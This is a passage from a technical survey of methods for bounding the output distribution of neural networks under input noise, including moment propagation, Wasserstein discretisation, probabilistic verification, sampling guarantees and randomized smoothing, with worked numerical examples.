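If the network ends there, its mean and variance are still exact. But if the result feeds another ReLU, the formulas no longer apply, because they assume a Gaussian input. The usual remedy is moment matching, which replaces each layer's distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance before applying the formulas to the next layer.

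Moment matching can produce large errors. Suppose another unit computes ReLU(y − 1), where y is the ramp network's output. Since y never exceeds 1, the unit always outputs 0. Moment matching treats y − 1 as Gaussian with mean −0.5 and variance 0.185, which gives the unit a mean output of 0.026. If the unit's outgoing weight is 1,000, the predicted mean is wrong by 26. Kuang and Lin construct a similar network with step activations and conclude that the error has no upper limit. They also note that computing a network's output distribution exactly is NP-hard, so no practical formula is likely to work for every deep network.

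The central limit theorem supports the Gaussian approximation. Each unit in a wide network adds up many values, and a sum of many values that depend only weakly on each other is close to Gaussian. Wright and colleagues call this a loose justification, and it gives little support for using the approximation in a narrow regression network or one whose units are strongly correlated.

### How good is the approximation in practice?

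Wright and colleagues tested their method on random ReLU networks with 100 inputs and 100 units per hidden layer. In each of 200 trials, they compared its results with a simulation of 75,000 inputs. The simulated variance was on average 1.010 times the computed variance for networks with four layers and 1.016 times for networks with eight. An earlier analytic method gave ratios of 1.155 and 1.067, and its results varied far more between trials. For a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the average ratios for the ten outputs were between 1.001 and 1.009.

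These errors are small, but the average ratio was above 1 in every test, so the computed variance tended to be slightly too small. Using it in Chebyshev's inequality would give a limit that is slightly too low, which is the unsafe direction.

Kuang and Lin drew one network from each of 36 random designs with more than one hidden layer and tested each network at three noise levels. They measured error as the KL divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, between each method's approximation and a Gaussian with the mean and covariance found by simulation. The test therefore measures errors in the mean and covariance but not in the shape of the distribution. At the highest noise level, the tangent method's divergence was typically about 340 times as large as that of Kuang and Lin's method. At the lowest level, where the tangent method should do well, their method was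 better in all 32 cases for which the tangent method gave a finite result.

Moment propagation can get the tails of the prediction distribution wrong even when the moments look right. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) tests it on networks trained to predict the energy use of buildings. In these networks, the randomness is in the weights of one layer instead of the input. Two versions of moment propagation got the means right but underestimated the probability of extreme values. The error was small on average over the test inputs but could be large for a particular input.

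Moment propagation also takes fairly little compute. For a layer of n units, computing WΣWᵀ takes about 2n³ multiplications, the same number as running 2n simulated predictions through that layer. With 100 units, that is 200 predictions, which would typically estimate the variance of a roughly Gaussian output only to within about 10%.

### Error bounds that give a rate, not a number

Kuang and Lin prove that moment matching quickly becomes more accurate as the noise shrinks. They measure error as the largest difference between the true and approximate averages of any smooth function of the output whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in size. When the noise's standard deviation s is small, this error is at most a constant times s⁴ after any number of layers, while the tangent method's error is generally proportional to s². Halving s therefore divides the moment-matching bound by 16 and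 the tangent method's error by about 4.

The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU, because it requires an activation with four bounded derivatives. It also leaves the constant unspecified, so a user can't use it to calculate a numerical bound for a particular network.

Tracking more than the mean and covariance can also improve accuracy. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, also propagate higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a layer's values depart from a Gaussian, for which they are zero. For random weights and polynomial activations, they prove that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K is the highest order tracked. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times smaller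 than sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

This guarantee averages over random weights, so it gives no bound for a single trained network. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for networks before training.

### From an input ellipsoid to an output range

Fazlyab and colleagues bound the prediction without using the Gaussian approximation inside the network. They choose a region that contains the noisy input with probability at least p, then find a set that contains the network's output for every input in that region. The prediction therefore falls in this set with probability at least p.

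The region is an ellipsoid, the set of inputs that satisfy

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ c

For Gaussian noise on n inputs, c comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of n squared standard normal variables. If the user knows only the mean and covariance of the noise, a version of Chebyshev's inequality gives c = n/(1 − p), which works for any noise distribution.

For the ramp network at x = 0.5 with σ = 0.1, a 95% region for Gaussian noise has c = 3.84, so it extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of x. Inputs in this region lie between 0.304 and 0.696, and so do their predictions. Without the Gaussian assumption, c = 20, so the region extends 4.47 standard deviations on either side and both ranges widen to between 0.053 and 0.947.

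In a larger network, the hard step is bounding the output over the ellipsoid. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y² = zy

and together these conditions describe it exactly. Much as LipSDP does, the method attaches multipliers to such conditions, adds others that link pairs of units, and solves a semidefinite program. The solution is an ellipsoid that contains every output the region can produce. With a single numerical output, it is simply an interval. The proof relies on a weighted combination of the conditions instead of enforcing each one separately, so the interval can be wider than necessary.

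For deeper networks, the method can work layer by layer only if no layer is wider than the one before it and the weight matrices have full rank. Many regression MLPs expand a few inputs into dozens of hidden units, so they need a single larger program that covers all the layers. Fazlyab and colleagues tested random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 units, and two outputs. They plotted the 95% ellipsoids against 10,000 sampled outputs but gave no numerical measure of how loose the ellipsoids were.

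With many inputs, the method gives loose bounds even if its second step is exact. For the earlier sum of 100 inputs with Gaussian errors, the 95% ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1.115, within which the sum can change by up to 11.15 in either direction. The true 95% range is 1.96 in either direction, because the errors almost never all push the sum the same way. Dividing the noise into many regions can give guaranteed bounds on the whole output distribution, but it takes more computation.

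### Replacing the noise with a finite set of points

If a network's input can take only finitely many values, its output distribution is easy to compute by running the network on each one. In *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) replace the noisy input with a finite set of points and prove a bound on the resulting error.

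They measure the error with the Wasserstein distance. Given two distributions P and Q, consider every way of drawing a pair (u, v) so that u follows P and v follows Q. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root mean squared gap that any such pairing achieves:

W₂(P, Q) = min √E[‖u − v‖²]

If Q is P shifted by 0.3, for example, the distance is 0.3.

The method works as follows:

1. Divide the input space into regions and choose a point cₖ for each. Let πₖ be the probability that the noisy input falls in region k.
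2. Run the network on each point. The approximate output distribution takes the value f(cₖ) with probability πₖ.
3. For each region, find numbers αₖ and βₖ such that ‖f(x) − f(cₖ)‖² ≤ αₖ‖x − cₖ‖² + βₖ for every x in the region.

Pairing each noisy input with its own region's point then gives

W₂ ≤ √( Σ αₖDₖ + Σ πₖβₖ )

where Dₖ is region k's contribution to the mean squared distance between the noisy input and its assigned point. The minimum over all pairings can't be larger than the result for this one. The coefficient αₖ limits the squared slope, while βₖ limits the total change, which helps in outlying regions if the network's output is bounded. Figueiredo and colleagues calculate both with linear bound propagation.

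As an example, the inputs to the ramp network with σ = 1 can be split at 0 and 1 into three regions, represented by the points −0.641, 0.5 and 1.641. The approximate prediction is then 0 with probability 0.31, 0.5 with probability 0.38, and 1 with probability 0.31. The network is flat in the outer regions, so they add no error. In the middle region α = 1, and the bound on W₂ is 0.176. Using the global Lipschitz constant of 1 in every region would give 0.443, because the bound would then include the distances between the outer inputs and their points.

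The method assumes that the user knows the noise distribution, that this distribution has finite variance, and that the network is piecewise Lipschitz, as MLPs with the usual activations are. The noise need not be Gaussian. A second theorem covers cases where the user knows only that the noise distribution lies within a distance θ of a stated distribution, such as one estimated from sensor data. The coefficients must then hold over all inputs instead of one region, and adding more points no longer reduces the bound to zero.

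The main limit is the number of noisy inputs. In the general convergence theorem, the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On a simple bounded linear function, 1,000 well-placed points gave an error bound of 0.009 with one input and 0.21 with four.

The proved bound can also be much larger than the actual error. In one test, Figueiredo and colleagues repeatedly applied a neural network layer with three inputs to its own output, adding fresh noise each time. After one step, the proved bound was 0.121, while a simulation estimated the actual error at 0.012. After 50 steps, the bound was 0.160 and the estimated error was 0.010. A bound based only on the Lipschitz constant had reached 0.356 by then.

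A related method proves an error bound for Gaussian approximations when the weights are random. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) replaces each layer's distribution with finitely many points and passes them through the activation exactly. The next layer's Gaussian weights turn the points into a mixture of Gaussians, and the method adds up the W₂ error across layers. In a trained network with fixed weights, the points remain points instead of becoming a Gaussian mixture. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) adapts the mixture approach to control systems, where new Gaussian noise enters at each time step.

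### What a distance bound says about means and tails

Adams and colleagues point out that two distributions that are close in W₂ must have similar means and variances. For a single numerical output, if the W₂ distance is at most w, the true mean and standard deviation each lie within w of the approximate ones. The three-point approximation of the ramp network has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.393. With w = 0.176, the true mean must be between 0.324 and 0.676, and the true standard deviation between 0.217 and 0.569. The exact values are 0.5 and 0.430. Unlike moment matching, a W₂ bound gives guaranteed limits for a network of any depth.

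The guarantee for tails is weaker. If the true output is at least b + t, either the approximate output paired with it is above b or the two differ by at least t. This gives

P(true output ≥ b + t) ≤ P(approximate output > b) + w²/t²

With b = 1 and t = 0.5, the three-point approximation guarantees only that the probability of the prediction reaching 1.5 is at most 0.12, although the prediction never exceeds 1. Lowering this bound to 0.001 requires w to be at most 0.016. For the ramp network, dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into 12 equal regions is enough, but that accuracy may not be achievable with many noisy inputs.

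The distance can also be small despite a rare but very large error. If two output distributions agree except for a one-in-a-million chance that the true prediction is 100 units away, the distance between them is at most √(10⁻⁶ × 100²) = 0.1. A proved bound of 0.1 therefore can't rule out such an error.

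## Can the probability of an unacceptable prediction be bounded?

There are two ways to bound the probability that input noise pushes a prediction past a stated limit. One divides the input space into cells, proves which cells give acceptable predictions, and adds up the cells' probabilities. These bounds hold for certain, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of noisy inputs. The other method runs the network on randomly sampled noisy inputs. It works for any network and any number of inputs, but its bounds hold only with a stated confidence. Both methods assume that the user knows the noise distribution. They bound the probability directly, whereas a variance or a Wasserstein distance limits it only loosely.

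### Adding up cells

Suppose a prediction of 0.8 or more is unacceptable, and the ramp network's input is 0.5 plus Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. We cut the input line into cells at every multiple of 0.5 and bound the prediction over each cell. Cells below 0.5 are acceptable because their predictions stay below 0.8, and cells above 1 are unacceptable because their predictions are always 1. The cell from 0.5 to 1 is undecided because its predictions range from 0.5 to 1.

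The unacceptable cells have a total probability of 0.159, so an unacceptable prediction is at least that likely. The acceptable cells have a total probability of 0.5, so an unacceptable prediction has a probability of at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Narrower cells give tighter bounds:

| Cell width | Undecided cell | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.159 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.159 | 0.309 |
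| 0.125 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.227 | 0.309 |
| True value | | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided cells, so splitting any other cell does not narrow it. If the one undecided cell starts with width 0.5, halving it nine times brings the gap below 0.001.

The table assumes exact ranges for each cell, which linear bounds provide here because neither hidden unit changes sign inside a cell. Interval arithmetic gives looser ranges. At cell widths of 0.5 and 0.25, it leaves every cell above 1 undecided, so the lower bound on the probability would be 0.

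The decisions about cells depend only on the network, so they remain valid if the noise changes. With σ = 0.25, the cells of width 0.125 show that the probability is between 0.067 and 0.159, without any new analysis of the network. The true probability is 0.115.

### Splitting the cells that matter most

The verifier by Boetius and colleagues automates this procedure with branch and bound:

1. Start with a single cell that contains every possible input, and with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability.
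2. Pick the undecided cells with the largest probabilities and bound the prediction over each one with CROWN.
3. Add the probability of each unacceptable cell to the lower bound, and subtract the probability of each acceptable cell from the upper bound.
4. Split each remaining cell in two along one input, and repeat.

The starting cell can be infinite, so Gaussian noise doesn't have to be truncated. The verifier splits an infinite range at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the remaining infinite piece soon has a negligible probability. If the noise is independent across inputs, a cell's probability is the product of one probability per input. For correlated Gaussian noise, one can add an affine first layer that turns independent noise into correlated noise.

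The bounds are valid whenever the user stops, because the cells don't overlap and each decision about a cell is proved. Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability if the prediction has zero probability of equalling the limit. The ramp network breaks this condition when the limit is exactly 1, because 16% of its predictions equal 1. Interval arithmetic would then never decide the cells above x = 1, because the ranges it computes for them always extend slightly below 1.

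One test used an ACAS Xu network, from the family of aircraft-avoidance networks described earlier. Two of its five inputs varied by up to 5% of their full range around each of 25 reference points, and the task was to bound the probability of each of the network's five possible recommendations. The 125 problems took an average of 21 seconds each, and the slowest took 209 seconds. SpaceScanner, an earlier tool, took an average of 33 minutes on faster hardware, according to its developers. The two studies used different reference points, but that is unlikely to explain an almost hundredfold difference.

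The problem is much harder when all five inputs vary. The next table shows bounds on the share of inputs that violate a standard safety property, with inputs drawn uniformly from the region the property covers. The exact values come from another tool, ProVe_SLR.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
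| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

A user who only needs to show that the rate is below 5% can do so in 10 seconds, but showing that it is below 1.5% for network 4,3 would take more than an hour.

### The cost of each extra input

With one noisy input, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable inputs is typically a few separate points, each in a single cell. With two inputs, it is a curve, and halving the cell width roughly doubles the number of cells the curve crosses. With n inputs, halving the width multiplies that number by about 2ⁿ⁻¹ but only halves the gap between the bounds. For nine inputs, each halving of the gap therefore needs about 256 times as many cells.

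Boetius and colleagues saw this growth on networks that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They checked whether the networks predict high incomes at similar rates for men and women. With a hidden layer of ten units, their verifier finished within 30 minutes for up to seven inputs but reached the one-hour time limit with eight. Network size mattered much less, and with four inputs even a layer of 10,000 units made little difference, perhaps because the larger networks had not learned a more complicated boundary.

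No method is likely to avoid this kind of growth for every network. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting a network's unacceptable inputs on a finite grid is #P-complete. #P problems ask how many solutions an NP problem has, which is at least as hard as asking whether it has any. The proof uses the construction that turns a 3SAT formula into a network. Each assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one unacceptable input, so counting the inputs also counts the assignments. Under uniform noise, the probability of an unacceptable prediction is this count divided by the number of grid points, so computing it exactly is #P-hard.

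Placing the cuts better can still help a great deal. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to find where the boundary probably lies. Within an undecided cell, the method keeps mostly the samples whose outputs are close to the limit and fits a regression tree to them, a simple model that splits the data on one input at a time. The tree's leaves are boxes that become the new cells, and the method then tries to decide each one with CROWN. The samples affect only where the cuts are made, so an unlucky draw can slow the method but can't make its bounds false.

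On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the gap between the bounds was 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds. An earlier tool, ProbStar, had gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and took 145 to 747 seconds. A basic branch-and-bound method that always halves a cell's longest side reached the two-hour time limit on all nine. These timeouts make the basic method look worse than it is, because branch and bound has valid bounds whenever it stops. In a separate test on tanh networks, Li and colleagues recorded the basic method's bounds after at most 30 minutes. The gaps were 0.016 to 0.23, compared with 0.014 to 0.078 for their own method.

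Li and colleagues also tested nine-input networks that control a simulated rocket landing. In four cases the gaps were 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65. A gap of 0.65 leaves the probability largely unknown. They acknowledge that growth in the number of cells is still a problem for their method in the worst case.

### Bounding the whole output distribution

The methods described so far need a limit, such as 0.8, chosen in advance. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) bounds the distribution function F(y), the probability that the prediction is at most y, for any y. These bounds also bound the probability of exceeding a limit y, which is 1 − F(y).

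The method works because a ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is affine on each. Inside one region, the inputs with f(x) ≤ y form another flat-sided region, which one can divide into simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their equivalents in other dimensions). If the noise density is a polynomial on each simplex, its integral there has an exact formula, and the sum of these integrals is F(y).

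For example, suppose the ramp network's input is uniform between −0.5 and 1.5, so the density is 0.5. F(0.8) is the sum of the contributions from the network's three pieces. Inputs below 0 all give predictions under 0.8 and contribute 0.25. Between 0 and 1, the inputs up to 0.8 contribute 0.4. Inputs above 1 contribute nothing. So F(0.8) = 0.65, and the probability that the prediction exceeds 0.8 is 0.35.

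A Gaussian density is not a polynomial, so the method bounds it above and below by constants on many small simplices. Integrating these two approximations gives upper and lower bounds on F. Unlike the cell methods, this one doesn't need to approximate a ReLU network, because it cuts each region exactly where the prediction equals y.

For tanh and other smooth increasing activations, the method replaces each activation with piecewise linear functions above and below it. This produces two ReLU networks, one with output never below the original's and one with output never above it. The higher network's output is at or below y less often, so it gives the lower bound on F, and the lower network gives the upper bound. Kofnov and colleagues prove that with enough pieces the bounds converge to F(y) wherever F has no jump. The ramp network's F jumps at 0 and 1, the two values the network outputs with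 positive probability.

Their regression experiment used a diabetes dataset and a ReLU network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. For each of 73 test cases, they added Gaussian noise to one randomly chosen feature. The noise was large, with a standard deviation equal to that feature's spread across the test set. They computed upper and lower bounds on F at 20 output values per case, and the two bounds differed by 0.013 on average.

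They then estimated F from 100 million random samples. On average, 7 of the 20 estimates fell outside the proved bounds. The estimates were probably still very accurate. With that many samples, an inequality derived below gives 99% confidence that the whole estimated curve is within 0.00016 of the true one. Kofnov and colleagues explain that estimates fall outside the bounds where F is nearly flat, because the bounds there are so tight that a tiny random error is enough to cross them.

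The number of estimates outside the bounds is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. The average gap between the proved bounds is about 80 times the sampling error, so for most purposes sampling gives a more precise estimate of F. The proved bounds have the advantage that an unlucky draw cannot make them wrong.

The method is practical only for small networks with few noisy inputs. The number of affine regions can grow in proportion to wⁿᴸ, where w is the largest layer width, n the number of noisy inputs and L the number of layers. For three layers with a maximum width of 32, that is about 33,000 regions with one noisy input and 3.5 × 10¹³ with three. Many of these regions never occur in practice, but even so, the experiments use at most three noisy inputs.

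The theorems also require noise with a finite range, so Gaussian noise has to be cut off. A user can correct for this by adding the probability of the missing tails to the upper bound on F. Cutting the noise at four standard deviations adds about 0.00006 for one input and about 0.0006 for ten independent inputs. The correction matters only when the acceptable failure probability is very small.

### Many inputs, one linear bound

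According to Kofnov and colleagues, PROVEN, a method from 2019, uses CROWN to find linear bounds that hold over the whole range of the noise, then bounds the probability that these linear functions cross the limit. It does this without dividing the input space.

Suppose f(x + e) ≤ a·(x + e) + c for all allowed noise e. The prediction can then reach the limit only if the right-hand side does. If the noise on each input is independent, has mean zero and never exceeds r in size, then a·e is a sum of independent bounded terms. Hoeffding's inequality gives

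P(a·e ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2r²‖a‖²))

where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. In the earlier example of a sum of 100 inputs, each off by at most 0.1, the worst-case error is 10. The inequality shows that the sum is too high by 3.04 or more at most 1% of the time. Adding inputs helps here, because independent errors partly cancel.

PROVEN's bound can be useless when there are few inputs. If the ramp network's input is 0.5 plus uniform noise between −1 and 1, the best upper line that CROWN's relaxation allows for this purpose is 0.75x + 0.375. This line equals 0.75 at the clean input, which is 0.05 below the limit of 0.8. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability of an unacceptable prediction by 0.998, but the true probability is 0.35. Kofnov and colleagues also point out that PROVEN cannot use more computing time to tighten its bounds.

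### What random samples can establish

Sampling requires only the ability to run the network on noisy inputs. Let p be the true probability of an unacceptable prediction. The chance that N independent samples are all acceptable is (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 10,000 and p = 0.00046, this is about 1%, and it is smaller for any larger p. If a user draws 10,000 samples and concludes that p is below 0.00046 when all are acceptable, this procedure gives a false bound at most about 1% of the time.

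For a general confidence level 1 − β, the bound after N samples without failure is

1 − β^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/β)/N

If some samples fail, the bound is the largest p that would still give at least a 1% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. With 10,000 samples, one failure raises the bound to about 0.00066, and five to about 0.0013.

At 99% confidence, showing that p is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million samples without failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes 4.6 billion. Raising the confidence to 99.999% takes 2.5 times as many samples, because the number depends on β only through a logarithm. The higher confidence matters when a user repeats the procedure for many inputs. Of 1,000 bounds, up to 10 can be expected to be false at 99% confidence each, while at 99.999% there is at most a 1% chance that any is false.

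For moderate probabilities, sampling is far faster than adding up cells. On ACAS Xu network 4,3, where 1.43% of inputs violate the property, 10,000 samples would typically contain about 143 violations, which gives an upper bound of about 1.73% with 99% confidence. The branch-and-bound verifier took an hour to prove an upper bound of 1.75%.

Sampling can also bound the whole distribution function F. Let F̂(y) be the share of the N sampled predictions that are at most y. For a single y, each sample counts as 1 or 0, with mean F(y). The derivation follows the one for the Gaussian concentration inequality. For any s > 0, the average of exp(s × (count − mean)) for one sample is at most exp(s²/8), so F̂(y) exceeds F(y) by at least ε with probability at most exp(Ns²/8 − sNε). This bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2Nε²). Including errors in the other direction doubles it to 2exp(−2Nε²).

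The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality is stronger. It gives the same limit for the largest error over all values of y at once:

P(max over y of |F̂(y) − F(y)| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 with N = 10,000 gives ε = 0.016. A user can choose the limit after looking at the samples without invalidating the guarantee. For the ramp network with σ = 0.5, 10,000 samples would place the probability of exceeding 0.8 within 0.016 of the sampled share, a tighter bound than the cells of width 0.125 give.

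The DKW inequality uses the same error allowance everywhere, including the tails, where this makes the bound loose. If none of the 10,000 samples exceeds a limit chosen in advance, the inequality bounds the probability of exceeding it at 0.016, while the direct calculation gives a bound of 0.00046.

Marzari and colleagues' 2023 method combines sampling with exact verification. It repeatedly cuts the input region in two and keeps one part at random. It then counts exactly the inputs in the small remaining region that give unacceptable predictions, and doubles the count once for every cut. This estimate is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it is four or more times too large in at most a quarter of runs. Taking the smallest estimate from five runs and dividing it by 4 therefore gives a lower bound on the true count with over 99.9% confidence. The bound can show that a network fails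 too often, but showing that it fails rarely enough would require an upper bound.

### The SAVER toolbox

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) packages two sampling guarantees as software. The user specifies a set of acceptable outputs and the required probability that the output falls inside it. SAVER reduces each sampled output to its signed distance from the edge of the set, which is negative inside and positive outside. It can then test whether the requirement holds and calculate how far the set must grow, or could shrink, to just meet it.

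One option applies the DKW inequality to the signed distances. The other, called scenario optimization, moves the edge of the set until it just contains every sample. To guarantee that at least a share 1 − Δ of all outputs lies inside, with confidence 1 − β, SAVER asks for

N ≥ (1/Δ) × e/(e − 1) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

samples. With Δ and β both 0.001, this is 12,510. The DKW option needs 3,800,452 samples to estimate the distribution to within 0.001 at the same confidence. Scenario optimization needs fewer because it settles one question instead of estimating a whole curve. Its formula is designed for more general problems. When only the size of the set varies, the argument for samples without failure shows that 6,905 are enough.

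Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried both options on a small ReLU network with four inputs and Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Sampling works with such noise, although moment propagation doesn't. They started with a circle of radius 20,000 and a target probability of 99.9%. Scenario optimization reduced the radius to about 16,200, and the DKW option to about 770.

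The two radii have different guarantees, however. The DKW radius contains 99.9% of the samples, but that share can exceed the true probability by up to 0.1 percentage points, so the proved probability is 99.8%. Scenario optimization proves the full 99.9%, but its radius depends on the most extreme sample, which can be very large under Cauchy noise.

Another test covered a whole system, in which the regression network TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera images, and a controller steers using those estimates. The researchers added Gaussian noise to every pixel and asked whether the aircraft would be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres, with at least 90% probability. The DKW option required 381 simulated runs, which took two hours, and the answer was no. The suggested wider limit was 1.9 metres with the DKW option and 2.25 metres with scenario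 optimization. With so few runs, the DKW option allows an error of 10 percentage points, so the proved probability of being within 1.9 metres is only 80%.

Dividing the input space into cells would be infeasible for this system because it has many noisy pixels and includes a simulator. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many pixels are noisy or on the simulator.

### Why samples can't bound the worst case

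Suppose the ramp network's noise is uniform between −1 and 1, and we add this term to its output:

100 × (ReLU(t) − 2ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2)), where t = 1,000,000x

The term added to the original network is zero except for inputs between 0 and 0.000002, where it rises to 100 and falls back to zero. Only one in a million noisy inputs lands there, so 10,000 samples miss the spike 99% of the time. If they miss it, both networks produce identical samples. Any calculation based on the samples alone must give the same answer for both, although the original network never exceeds 1 and the altered one reaches about 100.

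The statistical guarantee still holds, because a failure probability of one in a million is below its bound of 0.00046. But to bound the largest prediction, a user needs information beyond the samples, such as the network's weights or a proved limit on its slope.

A slope limit helps because inputs near one with a very high prediction must also have high predictions. If L is a valid Lipschitz constant, every input in the ball of radius d around the worst input gives a prediction within Ld of the maximum, so one sample in that ball is enough to put the largest sampled prediction within Ld of the maximum. In a square with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.1 covers 3% of the area, and about 150 samples hit it with 99% probability. With ten inputs, the ball covers about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the volume, and the same probability requires about 18 billion samples. These figures assume that the whole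 ball fits inside the allowed region. If the worst input lies in a corner, as it often does, only 1/1,024 of the ten-dimensional ball is inside, and the user needs about a thousand times as many samples.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines random samples with knowledge of the weights. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs a linear relaxation such as CROWN but replaces the proved range of each hidden unit with the range seen in the samples. The sampled ranges are narrower, so the linear bounds on each ReLU are tighter. On a toy network whose true output ranges from −33 to 18.9, CROWN gives a range of −42 to 24.3, and PT-LiRPA with 10,000 samples gives −34.4 to 24.2.

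PT-LiRPA's narrower range has a weaker guarantee. Under its basic theorem, the bound holds, with a chosen confidence, for at least a chosen share of the inputs in the region. For a network with 100 hidden units, the formula requires about 920,000 samples per unit to cover 99.9% of the inputs with 99% confidence. Sampling the output directly is easier for a user who only wants to bound the prediction. The smallest of 4,603 sampled predictions is a lower bound for 99.9% of the inputs, with the same confidence.

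PT-LiRPA is therefore more useful if its bounds can cover the whole region. A further theorem aims to achieve this by widening each sampled range by an amount estimated from the gaps between the most extreme samples. It relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest and smallest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. The theorem assumes that the unit's values follow a particular pattern near their limits. This approach can fail in the spike example, because samples that miss the spike contain no information about the values near its peak. For ReLU networks, the assumption is justified only after the method splits every ReLU into its active and inactive cases.

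In tests on image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified radii up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's and up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods, with at least 99% confidence. Some of this improvement comes from accepting a weaker guarantee. Marzari and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to formal verifiers, for problems those verifiers fail to resolve.

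## What does averaging over added noise guarantee?

Random samples can't bound the worst-case prediction of an arbitrary network, but they can bound the worst case of an average. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's prediction with such an average. The user deliberately adds Gaussian noise to the input, runs the network on many noisy copies and reports the mean prediction. With enough copies, this mean approaches the smoothed regressor

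g(x) = E f(x + e)

where the noise e has mean zero and an independent standard deviation of σ on each input.

The noise e is separate from the input error δ, which is already in the input before the user adds e and has an L2 norm of at most R. The certificate bounds how much δ can change the output of g. A certificate computed at a measured input covers every input within R of it, including the unknown true one.

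The certificate covers only g, so it gives no guarantee to someone using the original network f. The steep ramp from earlier rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.001, but with σ = 0.5, its smoothed version rises by only about 0.0008 over the same step.

### A bound from the output range

Suppose the network's predictions always lie in a range of width M. Moving the input from x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by a distance R without changing its shape. Now draw the plane halfway between the two centres. Every point on the side nearer x + δ becomes more likely, and every point on the other side becomes less likely. The plane is R/2 from each centre, so the side nearer x + δ has probability Φ(−R/2σ) before the move and Φ(R/2σ) after it. The difference is 2Φ(R/2σ) − 1. Moving that much probability can change the average prediction by at most M times as much, so

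|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ M(2Φ(R/2σ) − 1)

The worst case is a function that outputs its lowest value on one side of the plane and its highest on the other.

For the ramp network, M = 1. With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.080. The smoothed prediction at x = 0.5 is 0.5, and moving the input to 0.6 raises it to 0.568, so the true shift is 0.068.

For small R the bound is roughly 0.4MR/σ. The smoothed regressor therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.4M/σ, however steep the original network is. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n, although L∞ noise introduces the same factor of √n as before.

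*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a sharper bound that also uses the value of g(x). It makes little difference in the middle of the range, where it lowers the ramp's bound from 0.080 to 0.079, but helps a lot near the ends. If g(x) is 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same perturbation can raise it by at most 0.004 and lower it by at most 0.007.

### Taking the median instead

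The range bound is weak when the network can produce extreme outputs, even if it rarely does. The narrow spike from the previous section barely changes the ramp network's g, but it raises M to about 100 and the bound to about 8. The bound applies only when the outputs have a known range.

Chiang and colleagues therefore replace the mean of the noisy predictions with their median. Their proof uses a result that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, established for classifiers. Suppose an event has probability p when the noise is centred on x. When the centre moves by a distance of at most R, the probability of that event stays between

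Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

The extreme case is an event that happens on exactly one side of a plane perpendicular to δ. The plane is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre, and the move changes this distance by R/σ.

The upper bound on the median is the value y such that a share Φ(R/σ) of the noisy predictions at x are at most y. After any allowed perturbation, at least Φ(0), or half, of the noisy predictions are still at most y, so the median can't exceed y. The lower bound works the same way. With R/σ = 0.2, the median at any perturbed input lies between the 42.1st and 57.9th percentiles of the noisy predictions at the clean input.

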